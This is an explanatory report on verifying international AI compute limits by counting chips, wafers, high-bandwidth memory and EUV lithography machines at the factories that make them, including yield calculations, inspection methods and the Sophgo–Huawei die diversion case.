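# Monitoring Chip Fabs and High-Bandwidth Memory to Count AI Chips

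## How AI chips are made and why count them there

Chip production monitoring is a proposed way to establish how many AI chips exist by having inspectors count the chips and their main components at the factories that make them. The idea comes from research on how governments could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, so many proposed agreements limit computing power. A state that accepts such a limit will want some assurance that its rivals don't have more chips than they admit to.

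AI chips are easier to count at the factory than after they leave it. The factories are few, very large and fixed in place. A finished chip fits in the palm of a hand, and its owner can resell it, ship it abroad or move it to another building. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips are spread across data centers of every size and have many owners.

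### From blank wafer to server

The object to count is an accelerator, a finished package that joins memory to one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Examples include Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and Google's TPU.

An H100 begins as a wafer, a blank disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. The wafer goes into a fab, a chip factory, where each wafer entering production counts as one "wafer start", the usual unit of a fab's output. Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no fab. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by others), manufactures it.

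Inside the fab, lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch away or add material, following the pattern. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times over months to build up the chip in layers. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest layers in one pass. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light prints the coarser layers, and can print some of the fine ones if the fab exposes the same layer several times.

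The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Technicians test the dies electrically and then saw the wafer apart, a step called dicing. The share of dies that work, called the yield, varies, so a count of wafers does not translate directly into a count of chips. The conversion also depends on the chip, since Nvidia's H100 needs one large logic die and its later B200 joins two.

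Memory companies make memory dies on their own wafers, stack them vertically and wire them together through the silicon. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), sit right beside the logic die and supply it with data quickly. An H100 has five working stacks.

Advanced packaging combines logic dies and HBM stacks into one package. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the packager sets them side by side on a shared silicon base and mounts the whole on a substrate. The parts become an accelerator only once the package passes its final test. Electronics manufacturers then mount the accelerator on a circuit board and build the boards into servers, typically eight H100s to a server.

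The logic die is what most people picture as "the chip", but by 2025 it made up only 13–14% of what the leading chip designers spent on components, according to Epoch AI. Memory made up 63% and packaging another 15%.

### Few suppliers, unevenly tied to AI

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the world's EUV machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all run leading-edge logic fabs, but TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced logic for accelerators, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft also says that most AI chips at the time used TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants could run.

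HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor do some of the packaging assembly and testing, but TSMC dominates CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, see no alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. Many more manufacturers compete in server assembly.

A production step is easy to monitor when it has few suppliers, but how much monitoring reveals about AI depends on the share of output that goes into accelerators. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. An inspector in a leading-edge logic fab would mostly see processors for phones and computers, while one on a CoWoS line would see almost only accelerators.

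Epoch AI notes that AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, but had to wait for new capacity to get more HBM or CoWoS. Someone cheating by secretly making accelerators would therefore probably find spare logic wafers easier to get than spare memory. This may change somewhat as Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to the 3-nanometer process and AI takes a larger share of the most advanced fabs.

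China is the main exception to the single narrow supply chain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has an emerging domestic supply chain, and Huawei is one of the five vendors whose sales Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers.

### The ceiling argument

Counting chips at the factory is useful because nobody can use more chips than factories have made. Complete production records therefore give an upper limit on everyone's computing power, including that of people who lie about how much they have.

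Suppose that S is the stock of chips on the day counting begins, P is production since then, R is the number of chips whose destruction inspectors have confirmed, and V is the number they have located and verified. The number of chips that anyone could be hiding, H, then satisfies

H ≤ S + P − R − V

If chips burn out and nobody records it, the ceiling is higher than it needs to be, but it still holds. For this reason, the draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction. Leaving a chip out of both S and P is a much worse error, because it lifts the true number of hidden chips above the ceiling and nobody can tell from the sum.

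So the argument holds only if the count covers all relevant production, at every fab and packaging line, and the starting stock of chips is known.

A count of AI chips also needs a common unit, since accelerators differ greatly in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines as a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that these were equal to 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. Shipments had grown by about 65% over the previous quarter, but their total computing power had doubled because the mix had shifted to more powerful models. Inspectors who counted only packages would have missed a good part of the increase in computing power.

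Koopmanschap and Barten use public data to make a rough estimate of the ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. They start from a world total of 20.2 million chips. The underlying Epoch figure, about 20 million, is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical packages is different. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them, which leaves 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, and they put the ceiling at about a million chips.

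The result depends heavily on what counts as verified. Knowing which company owns a chip is weaker verification than knowing where the chip is, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounted for only 15% of the total. If chips count as verified only when their location is known, V falls to about 3 million and the ceiling rises to about 17 million. A perfect production count would not change this, because it would establish only how many chips exist, not where they are.

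### How the proposal developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors can examine a random sample of chips and detect forbidden training runs. The plan requires a complete count and list of AI chips, because inspectors cannot sample a chip that is not on the list.

Shavit therefore proposed counting chips on the production lines of high-end fabs. At the time, fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below. A documented chain of custody would track wafers and dies through dicing and packaging, and the last holder would be held responsible for any that went missing. A directory would then record the owner of each finished chip. Shavit thought the worldwide total might be "relatively straightforward" to determine, and was more concerned about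 the later steps, which took place at more sites. That concern still seems right for ordinary packaging but applies less to CoWoS.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed tracking chip transactions rather than the production line. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to an international registry, and each chip would carry a unique physical identifier, though how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. Sastry and colleagues also argued that it would be very hard to build a secret fab for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art, which supports the premise that the count covers all production.

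They also described using the same records for a more drastic policy, a legal limit on how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would cap the computing power available for AI. They acknowledged drawbacks, including higher prices and less investment in new fabs, and disagreed among themselves about which of the paper's policies would be desirable.

Several 2025 proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on manufacturers' own reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have fabs and suppliers report production volumes and sales to an international body, which would check the records through regular and surprise audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes putting inspectors and cameras inside fabs to check that capacity matches the company's claims and that there is no unauthorized production.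 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds surveillance to detect the construction of new fabs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives production a smaller role. Most of its six "layers" of verification, such as security features built into chips, sensors attached to them and whistleblower programs, are meant to reveal what chips are doing. Chain of custody is one mechanism among many, in which a verifier would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. Sampling suits the paper's aim of catching projects that use thousands of chips, but it would do little to catch someone hiding a few dozen.

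The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose the most extensive controls. Monitoring would cover the production of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Production would have to stop wherever inspectors could not track it, and the treaty's governing council could also cap annual output. The draft leaves the monitoring procedures, and even the definition of an AI chip, to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

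It takes a clear position on the starting stock, which Shavit had treated more lightly. Shavit conceded that governments might never locate some of the chips already sold, but expected those chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. Growth since then gives this some support. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, today's chips would make up 40% of cumulative computing power after one year and 16% after two.

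Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level, while a million H100s would, on the same assumptions, need 17 minutes. No real cluster of that size would run so efficiently, but at a fiftieth of the efficiency the job would still take less than a day. A million leftover old chips would therefore be a very large gap in an agreement this strict, and Scher and colleagues seem right to insist on closing it. The draft would give each country 120 days to find its existing clusters, move them into declared facilities and register the chips, with serial numbers where available.

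### Why not just look for the data centers?

Large data centers are hard to hide, and searching for them doesn't require access to anyone's factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. Facilities a tenth that size have cooling units that look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter shipping container. The two researchers think an owner who tries to hide a facility might be able to conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

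Chips that are not yet running give off no heat, so a search for hot buildings would miss them. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. A factory count would also include the other 4 million or so.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements to other methods. But searches are still needed to find chips made before the counting began, which production monitoring cannot do. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking of new chips works, this search is needed only once, when a country joins the agreement.

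## Counting wafers and dies in leading-edge fabs

A fab tracks its wafers closely because each is worth thousands of dollars by the end of production, and sending one to the wrong machine can ruin it. An inspector could therefore start from the fab's own count. The hard part is finding out whether that count is true and how many AI chips it represents. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some form of production tracking, but only three include fab inspections.

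### What a fab records

Wafers move through the fab in lots of up to 25, inside sealed plastic carriers that run on overhead rails from machine to machine. A laser engraves an identification number near each wafer's edge. The manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the factory floor, routes each lot and logs the machine, the settings and the time at each step. The log is long because a leading-edge wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps.

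Lithography machines print each layer through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and the set works only for that design. The fab's software has to select the right masks for every lot, so its log links each wafer to a design. Between steps, inspection machines scan wafers for flaws and record the position of each one. At the end, a tester touches the contacts of every die with fine needles, runs a test program and records the results in a wafer map, a grid with a pass or fail code for each die.

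An inspector could check much of this without learning how the fab makes its chips. Counting carriers and reading wafer numbers reveals very little. The full log is more sensitive because it contains the recipes, which foundries guard closely. TSMC's staff registered 656,387 trade secrets internally between 2013 and 2025. But the inspector needs only the log's columns for the lot number, the number of wafers, the mask set, and the dates when the lot started and finished or was scrapped.

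A fab could give inspectors a falsified extract of its log, but it needs a true log to run, so it would have to keep two and make the false one match what is physically in the building. Long production times help the inspector because an unrecorded wafer has to stay hidden for months. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one holds about 12,000 carriers at any moment. If 1% of them were missing from the declared log, an inspector who opened 300 carriers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared carrier. This works only if the inspector can choose from every carrier in the building, including those in ceiling storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes inventory audits and interviews with employees as additional checks, and some employees would probably know about a second log.

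### From wafers to working dies

A round wafer wastes some space at the edge. A common approximation for the number N of whole dies of area A that fit on a wafer of diameter d is

N ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The left-hand term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the subtraction removes the partial dies around the rim. For an 814 mm² die, the size of the H100's, on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate dies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives roughly 80 per wafer for Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a 665.61 mm² die, and the formula also gives 80.

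Some candidates will have defects, from stray particles or faults in the process. If defects fall independently of each other at an average density D, the share of dies with no defect follows the Poisson model:

Y = e^(−AD)

Real defects tend to cluster, so that some dies take several hits and more of the others escape. The Murphy model allows for this by letting the density vary:

Y = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / (AD)]²

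At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimeter, AD (die area times defect density) is 0.814. About 44% of the dies are then flawless under the Poisson model and 47% under the Murphy model, which gives 28 or 29 flawless dies per wafer.

Simple formulas like these predict the yields of real chips surprisingly well. When Nvidia moved its GPUs to TSMC's 7-nanometer process in 2020, about 41.5% of the dies were free of defects, according to CSIS. Nvidia's large die that year measured 826 mm², so the Poisson model implies 0.106 defects per square centimeter. Apple's A12 phone processor was made on the same process at roughly the same defect rate, but measured only 83 mm². The model predicts that 92% of A12 dies would be free of defects, and CSIS gives a yield of over 90%.

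But a die with defects can still be sold, because an AI chip consists largely of identical blocks and the designer includes more of them than the product needs. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, of which the main server version uses 132, so the manufacturer can switch off up to 12 faulty ones. If such blocks cover 80% of the die and only defects in the other 20% make it unusable, the usable yield is about e^(−0.2AD), or 85%. The table applies the same assumptions to other defect rates, for a wafer with 63 candidate dies.

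| Defects per cm² | Flawless dies (Poisson) | Flawless dies (Murphy) | Usable dies with spare blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 43 | 58 |
| 0.10 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 15 | 45 |

The last column is somewhat optimistic, because in real designs not every block can replace every other. Even so, spare blocks increase output and make it much less sensitive to the defect rate.

Yield also depends on which chips the seller counts as good. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that Huawei reduced the number of active AI cores between the Ascend 910 and the 910B, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at its Chinese foundry, SMIC. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on the 910B at 20%, while the Financial Times reported 40%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work with degraded performance.

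A fab that got 54 usable dies from a wafer could declare 28, justify that number with a textbook formula, and secretly keep the other 26. An inspector can't use the formulas to check the declaration, because the fab supplies the defect rate and knows far better than the inspector how many faults the design can tolerate. The only figure the inspector can rely on is the upper limit of 63, the most dies of that size that any fab can cut from a wafer. To get a tighter figure, the inspector has to make the fab account for the dies it says it threw away.

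### Which wafers carry AI chips

Monitors could learn little about AI chip production from even a perfect count of wafer starts. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, and it uses its 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes to make chips for flagship phones as well as the newest accelerators. Wafers for both go through the same machines in the same kind of carrier.

Suppose a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month reports 1% of them as phone wafers when they carry AI dies. At 54 usable dies per wafer, the fab would hide 54,000 AI dies a month, or more than 600,000 a year, while still reporting the correct number of wafers. So the verifier needs to know which product is on each wafer and have some way to check it.

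Masks are the best place to start because they fix the size and layout of the die, and a fab cannot make a product without them. TSMC develops mask technology in-house and offers it to customers as part of its service, which should make it easier to keep a complete register of mask sets. An inspector could match the register against the log and then look at a few wafers. Die size is visible on the wafer, and an 800 mm² die is clearly not a phone processor, which is typically around 100 mm².

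The test equipment also helps identify the chip. The needles that touch the die fit only one arrangement of contacts, and a program that tests thousands of multiplication units and several connections to high-bandwidth memory is almost certainly for an accelerator.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses fab monitoring for a different purpose, enforcing a ban on improving AI chips. It notes that foundries see much of their customers' designs, and that analysts can infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking apart a finished chip. Both methods would also distinguish AI chips from others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking that a fab makes only authorized designs. This may be easier in practice, because an inspector only has to recognize the listed designs and can treat anything else as a violation.

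A designer could still try to disguise an accelerator as a chip for network switches or cryptocurrency mining, since those chips can also be large and repetitive. The designer could add circuits for the declared purpose, or lock part of the chip and unlock it after delivery. A complicit fab could print a few AI dies among phone dies on the same wafer, much as foundries already combine several customers' prototypes. These tricks would work well against an inspector who read only product names, but most would fail if an expert examined a sample die under a microscope, because the arithmetic units take up too much of the area to hide.

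Splitting the design into smaller dies and joining them in the package is harder to deal with, because it is ordinary engineering. For example, four dies of 203.5 mm² can replace one of 814 mm². A wafer holds about 300 of the smaller dies, and at 0.1 defects per square centimeter 82% are flawless, enough for 61 complete sets of four. The same wafer yields only 28 flawless large dies. The links between dies take up some area and power, and spare blocks narrow the gap, but a rule that applied only to large dies would push designers toward something many of them want to do anyway. An inspector would have to check what each die does and which others it connects to, and the dies are joined only at packaging.

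### Good dies declared as scrap

Once inspectors know how many wafers a declared fab processes and which products they carry, the main way left to cheat inside the fab is to report good dies as bad. Every fab discards a lot of silicon, so discards alone don't raise suspicion. An employee could edit the wafer map, or an engineer could tighten the limits in the test program so that good dies fail. The fab could also report whole wafers as broken or used up in experiments.

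If a fab reports a usable yield of 80% when the true figure is 85%, it can hide about 3.15 usable dies per wafer, or 31,500 a month if it processes 10,000 AI wafers. Yields drift by that much in normal production, especially with a new product, so a comparison with earlier months would not prove that the fab had underreported.

Checks at the gate wouldn't help much either. Scher and colleagues, writing about data centers, cite the monitoring of former missile plants under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the sites, but could not enter the vehicles or the sites. Missiles weigh tonnes, but a bare 814 mm² die weighs about 1.5 grams, and a thousand of them would fit in a briefcase. The control has to be inside the fab, at the point where it separates good dies from bad.

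The most direct remedy for false scrap claims is for the fab to keep all its rejects until an inspector has watched a machine crush them. The fab could still cheat by substituting old rejects or dummies, but the equipment makes this harder. After dicing, the dies lie on a sheet of adhesive tape, and a machine picks off only the good ones. The rejects stay in place, so an inspector can count them and compare the gaps with the wafer map. If a wafer breaks, the inspector can weigh the fragments, which should total about 128 grams for a 300 mm wafer that has not been thinned. Dicing often takes place at a packaging plant, in which case the inspector has to follow the wafers there.

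Wafer maps are useful only if the fab can't rewrite them. The tester could send inspectors a copy of each map, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as soon as it finishes a wafer. Analysts could then check whether the failures look natural. Genuine failures cluster along scratches and near the wafer's edge, and many occur where an inspection machine had already recorded a flaw. Invented failures might be spread too evenly, though a careful cheat could imitate the natural pattern. And if someone has tightened the test limits, the map will accurately record the test results but list usable dies as failures.

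Random re-testing deals with that problem. Inspectors pick some of the rejects and run them through a test program that they have checked themselves. If a share f of the rejects is actually good, a sample of n dies will include at least one good die with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

An inspector can catch a fab under-reporting its yield by re-testing a small sample of rejected dies, because the hidden good dies are a much larger share of the rejects than of total output. If a fab reports a yield of 80% when the true yield is 85%, it has 12.6 rejects per wafer, and more than three of them, about a quarter, are good. Re-testing 11 rejects would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding a good one. Even if only one reject in a hundred were good, about 300 re-tests would give the same chance.

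In practice the sample would have to be bigger, because some borderline dies fail one day and pass the next, so a single reversal wouldn't prove fraud. Re-testing also finds nothing if the fab has already swapped the good dies for dead ones. Inspectors would therefore need the maps and the tape to show that the dies in the scrap are the original ones, and seals or cameras to cover the time between the fab's test and their visit. False scrap looks containable with all of these in place, but it would be very easy to get away with if inspectors had only a declared yield figure.

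### The dies that Sophgo ordered

In the largest known case of AI dies being diverted from a foundry, the deception concerned the customer, and nobody seems to have tampered with the wafer count. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is on a US trade blacklist, and TSMC states in its 2024 annual report that it stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020. Sophgo was a separate Chinese customer. It designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis and apparently has links to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*.

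Huawei gave its chip designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as its own, according to a Reuters report that TechSpot summarized. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter to the US Commerce Department that TSMC produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers on Sophgo's orders and that Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched a chip Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have one of its customer's chips, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company* (2025). Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Sophgo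 denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on the same blacklist as Huawei in January 2025.

*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, reported that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion because the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. In August 2026 the committee's chairman still described the penalty as potential.

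Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them. The yield formulas suggest that the estimates may differ because one counts only flawless dies and the other counts all usable ones. At an assumed price of about $10,000 per 7-nanometer wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers with 80 candidate dies each, or four million dies in all. At the defect rate implied by Nvidia's 2020 yield, about half of those, or two million, would be flawless. If three quarters were usable, the total would be three million.

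On the same assumption, TSMC's software would have tracked about 2,000 lots from start to finish, with the right masks and dates, but none would have carried Huawei's name. TSMC wrote in its annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips. That is a reasonable excuse for not identifying the customer, but a weaker one for not recognizing the product. Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. Huawei had planned to have TSMC make a 7-nanometer accelerator in 2020, so comparing the design with earlier ones might even have revealed similarities.

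Even in this case, inspectors who classified wafers by their masks would have added two or three million AI dies to the world total, and the ceiling on hidden chips would have been correct. They would have credited the dies to the wrong company but the right country, since Sophgo is Chinese too. If the front company had been based elsewhere, the national figures would also have been wrong.

Inspectors who relied on the customer's description could have missed the dies. The US Commerce Department is concerned that some designers have misrepresented the performance and intended use of their chips to foundries, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). New US rules no longer let fabs take a customer's specifications on trust, Morales reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026). CSIS sees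 a remaining risk that an approved designer could be tempted by the money to order dies on Huawei's behalf.

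## Lithography machines as a limit on capacity

Inspectors can't learn about secret fabs by counting wafers in declared ones. But every fab needs lithography machines, and ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. With a complete register of EUV machines, inspectors could work out where a secret EUV fab might be and calculate an upper limit on its output.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines how lithography machines might be monitored, as a hypothetical example, not a policy proposal. Suppliers and fabs would both report the machines they hold, and inspectors would search fabs for unreported machines. At the few largest suppliers, cameras and monitored gates might be used to check what leaves the site. Scher and colleagues also list EUV machines among the inputs to monitor.

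### What an EUV machine does

The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. The DUV machines that print the smallest features, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With an illustrative k₁ of 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so with the same k₁, a machine with an NA of only 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometers.

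EUV light is very hard to make. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis described the process in a March 2026 interview. The machine drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the tin into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mask and the wafer move quickly past the beam in opposite directions while the machine prints a field of 26 by 33 millimeters (858 mm²). It repeats this dozens of times to cover the wafer. An H100 die nearly fills one field.

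ASML has no competitor mainly because few people know how to make the parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Patel thinks it probably has fewer than a thousand people making them. ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s but did not reach mass production until around 2020. Chinese companies are trying to build their own machines and would also have to get from a working machine to mass production.

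The finished machine is about the size of a bus. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on several planes and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Patel puts the price at $300–400 million. Dividing the €11.6 billion of 2025 EUV sales in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* by the number of machines gives a lower average of about €240 million. A buyer would find it very difficult to hide such a purchase from ASML, whose own engineers have to install the machine.

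### How many machines there are

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024, according to the *Financial performance* section of its 2025 annual report. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type with a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, and went to customers' research facilities. For 2026, ASML expected to ship about 65 machines of the standard type, according to StatementDog's transcript of its second-quarter call (2026).

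ASML's production is growing faster than analysts expected. In March Patel expected the company to make slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. By July it was preparing to raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years, according to Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026). That would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028. Even this won't fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The shortage helps a verifier a little, because every machine has known customers waiting for it and an unexplained delivery would stand out.

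Outsiders have only a rough idea of how many EUV machines are in use. Patel puts the number at 250 to 300, and a calculation from TSMC's count gives a similar result. TSMC had about 10 machines in 2019, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki (2024). DIGITIMES (2024) reported that TSMC's count had grown tenfold by 2023 and made up 56% of the world total. That implies about 180 machines worldwide in 2023, and adding the next two years' sales gives about 270 at the end of 2025. But "about 10" is rounded, and if TSMC started with 12, the same calculation gives more than 300.

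An error of 30 machines would be far too large for a verifier. ASML could remove this error by providing a list of serial numbers and delivery addresses, and inspectors could then visit each fab to check that the machines are there. Unlike dies, the machines are few enough to count individually and too large to carry out by hand.

### From machines to wafers

The number of finished wafers W that a machine can support each month depends on its speed r in wafers per hour, the share of time u that it is running, and the number n of EUV exposures, or passes, that each wafer needs:

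W = r × u × 730 / n

A lithography machine that exposes 160 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes about 93,000 passes in a month of about 730 hours. If each wafer needs 20 passes, that is enough for about 4,700 finished wafers.

The speed of 160 wafers an hour is the rating of an older model, the NXE:3600D. ASML's *Strategic report* gives a rating of 220 for the newer NXE:3800E, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives 260 for its successor. Patel estimates that machines achieve much less in practice, roughly 75 wafers an hour with 90% uptime. Difficult layers need more light than the ratings assume, which probably explains part of the gap. Patel's count of 20 passes is for a 3-nanometer wafer, which has about 70 masks in all. The other 50 or so layers use DUV.

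| Machine, at 20 EUV passes per wafer | Wafers per hour | Uptime | Finished wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate of real use | 75 | 90% | 2,500 |
| NXE:3600D at rated speed | 160 | 80% | 4,700 |
| NXE:3800E at rated speed | 220 | 90% | 7,200 |
| NXE:3800F at rated speed | 260 | 90% | 8,500 |

An upper limit on a fab's output has to hold even if a cheater runs the lithography machines as hard as possible, so inspectors would need to base it on the machines' rated speeds. A normal fab would then seem to be using only about a third of its capacity, so inspectors could not treat the unused two thirds as evidence of anything.

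The fab also has some control over the number of passes. If it replaced half of its EUV passes with extra DUV exposures, each EUV machine could support twice as many wafers. High-NA machines will reduce the number of passes, because they can print in one pass some layers that now need two or three. ASML announced that TSMC intends to use them in volume production from 2030. Upgrades can also raise capacity without adding machines. During 2025, ASML upgraded NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs to the full 220 wafers an hour.

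Worldwide, the number of lithography machines sets only a very loose limit on AI chip production. At Patel's speed, 270 machines working only on 3-nanometer logic could pattern about 8 million wafers a year. At 50 usable dies per wafer, that is 400 million H100-sized dies, compared with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Most of the machines are used to make other things, and there would not be enough memory or packaging to turn so many dies into accelerators.

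The calculation is more useful for a single site. At Patel's speed, a secret fab that started 10,000 wafers a month would need about four EUV machines, worth roughly €1 billion in total. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using the number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, to set an upper limit on what a facility could make. If a site has no EUV machines, that limit is zero for any process that needs EUV. One missing machine would be serious, because it could pattern more than 120,000 large dies a month if someone managed to install and run it elsewhere.

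Like Sastry and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten rule out a secret fab for frontier AI chips today. But they expect this to change if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, so they recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

Machine counts are almost useless for detecting small diversions from a declared fab. As an illustration, an inspectorate might want to detect the diversion of 32,000 large dies. At 50 usable dies per wafer, these come from 640 wafers, which need 12,800 EUV passes. One machine running at 160 wafers an hour and 80% uptime can do that in about four days. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month makes about 24 million passes a year, so the diversion would use 0.05% of them. If the fab hides good dies in its scrap, it needs no extra passes.

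Patel's figures also show that a register limited to logic fabs would miss many EUV machines. Chips for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems need about 2 million EUV passes. The 3-nanometer logic wafers take 1.1 million of these, and memory wafers take most of the rest. Memory makers therefore own machines that could pattern logic instead, though they would need a lot of other equipment and know-how to do so.

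### What the machines record

Records of how much each machine is used would be more informative than a count of machines. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, who install, repair and upgrade machines in customers' fabs. ASML therefore has to know where working machines are and which parts they have received. An undeclared machine would also need engineers and spare parts. Its owner could take parts from declared machines for a while, but those machines would then need replacement parts unusually often.

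Worn parts are physical evidence that a machine has been running. Some components of the light source wear out with use, and ASML takes many parts back for repair and reuse. A worn part from a supposedly idle machine would be hard to explain, although wear varies too much to reveal a few hundred extra wafers.

ASML also seems to have some information on how many wafers its customers expose. Its chief executive wrote that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025. ASML works closely with customers on those machines, which are still in development, so it may know less about ordinary production. But it attributes part of the 26% rise in its 2025 service and upgrade income to customers using their machines more, which suggests that it measures usage more widely.

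The fab would be expected to hold the detailed logs, because it owns the machines and their settings reveal its process. ASML writes the control software and sells a computing platform that gathers data from lithography and measuring machines. Its engineers use AI to diagnose faults. Private service contracts presumably determine how much of this data they can see remotely and whether they may share any of it. An inspectorate would need permission from both companies, and the fab would have more reason to refuse.

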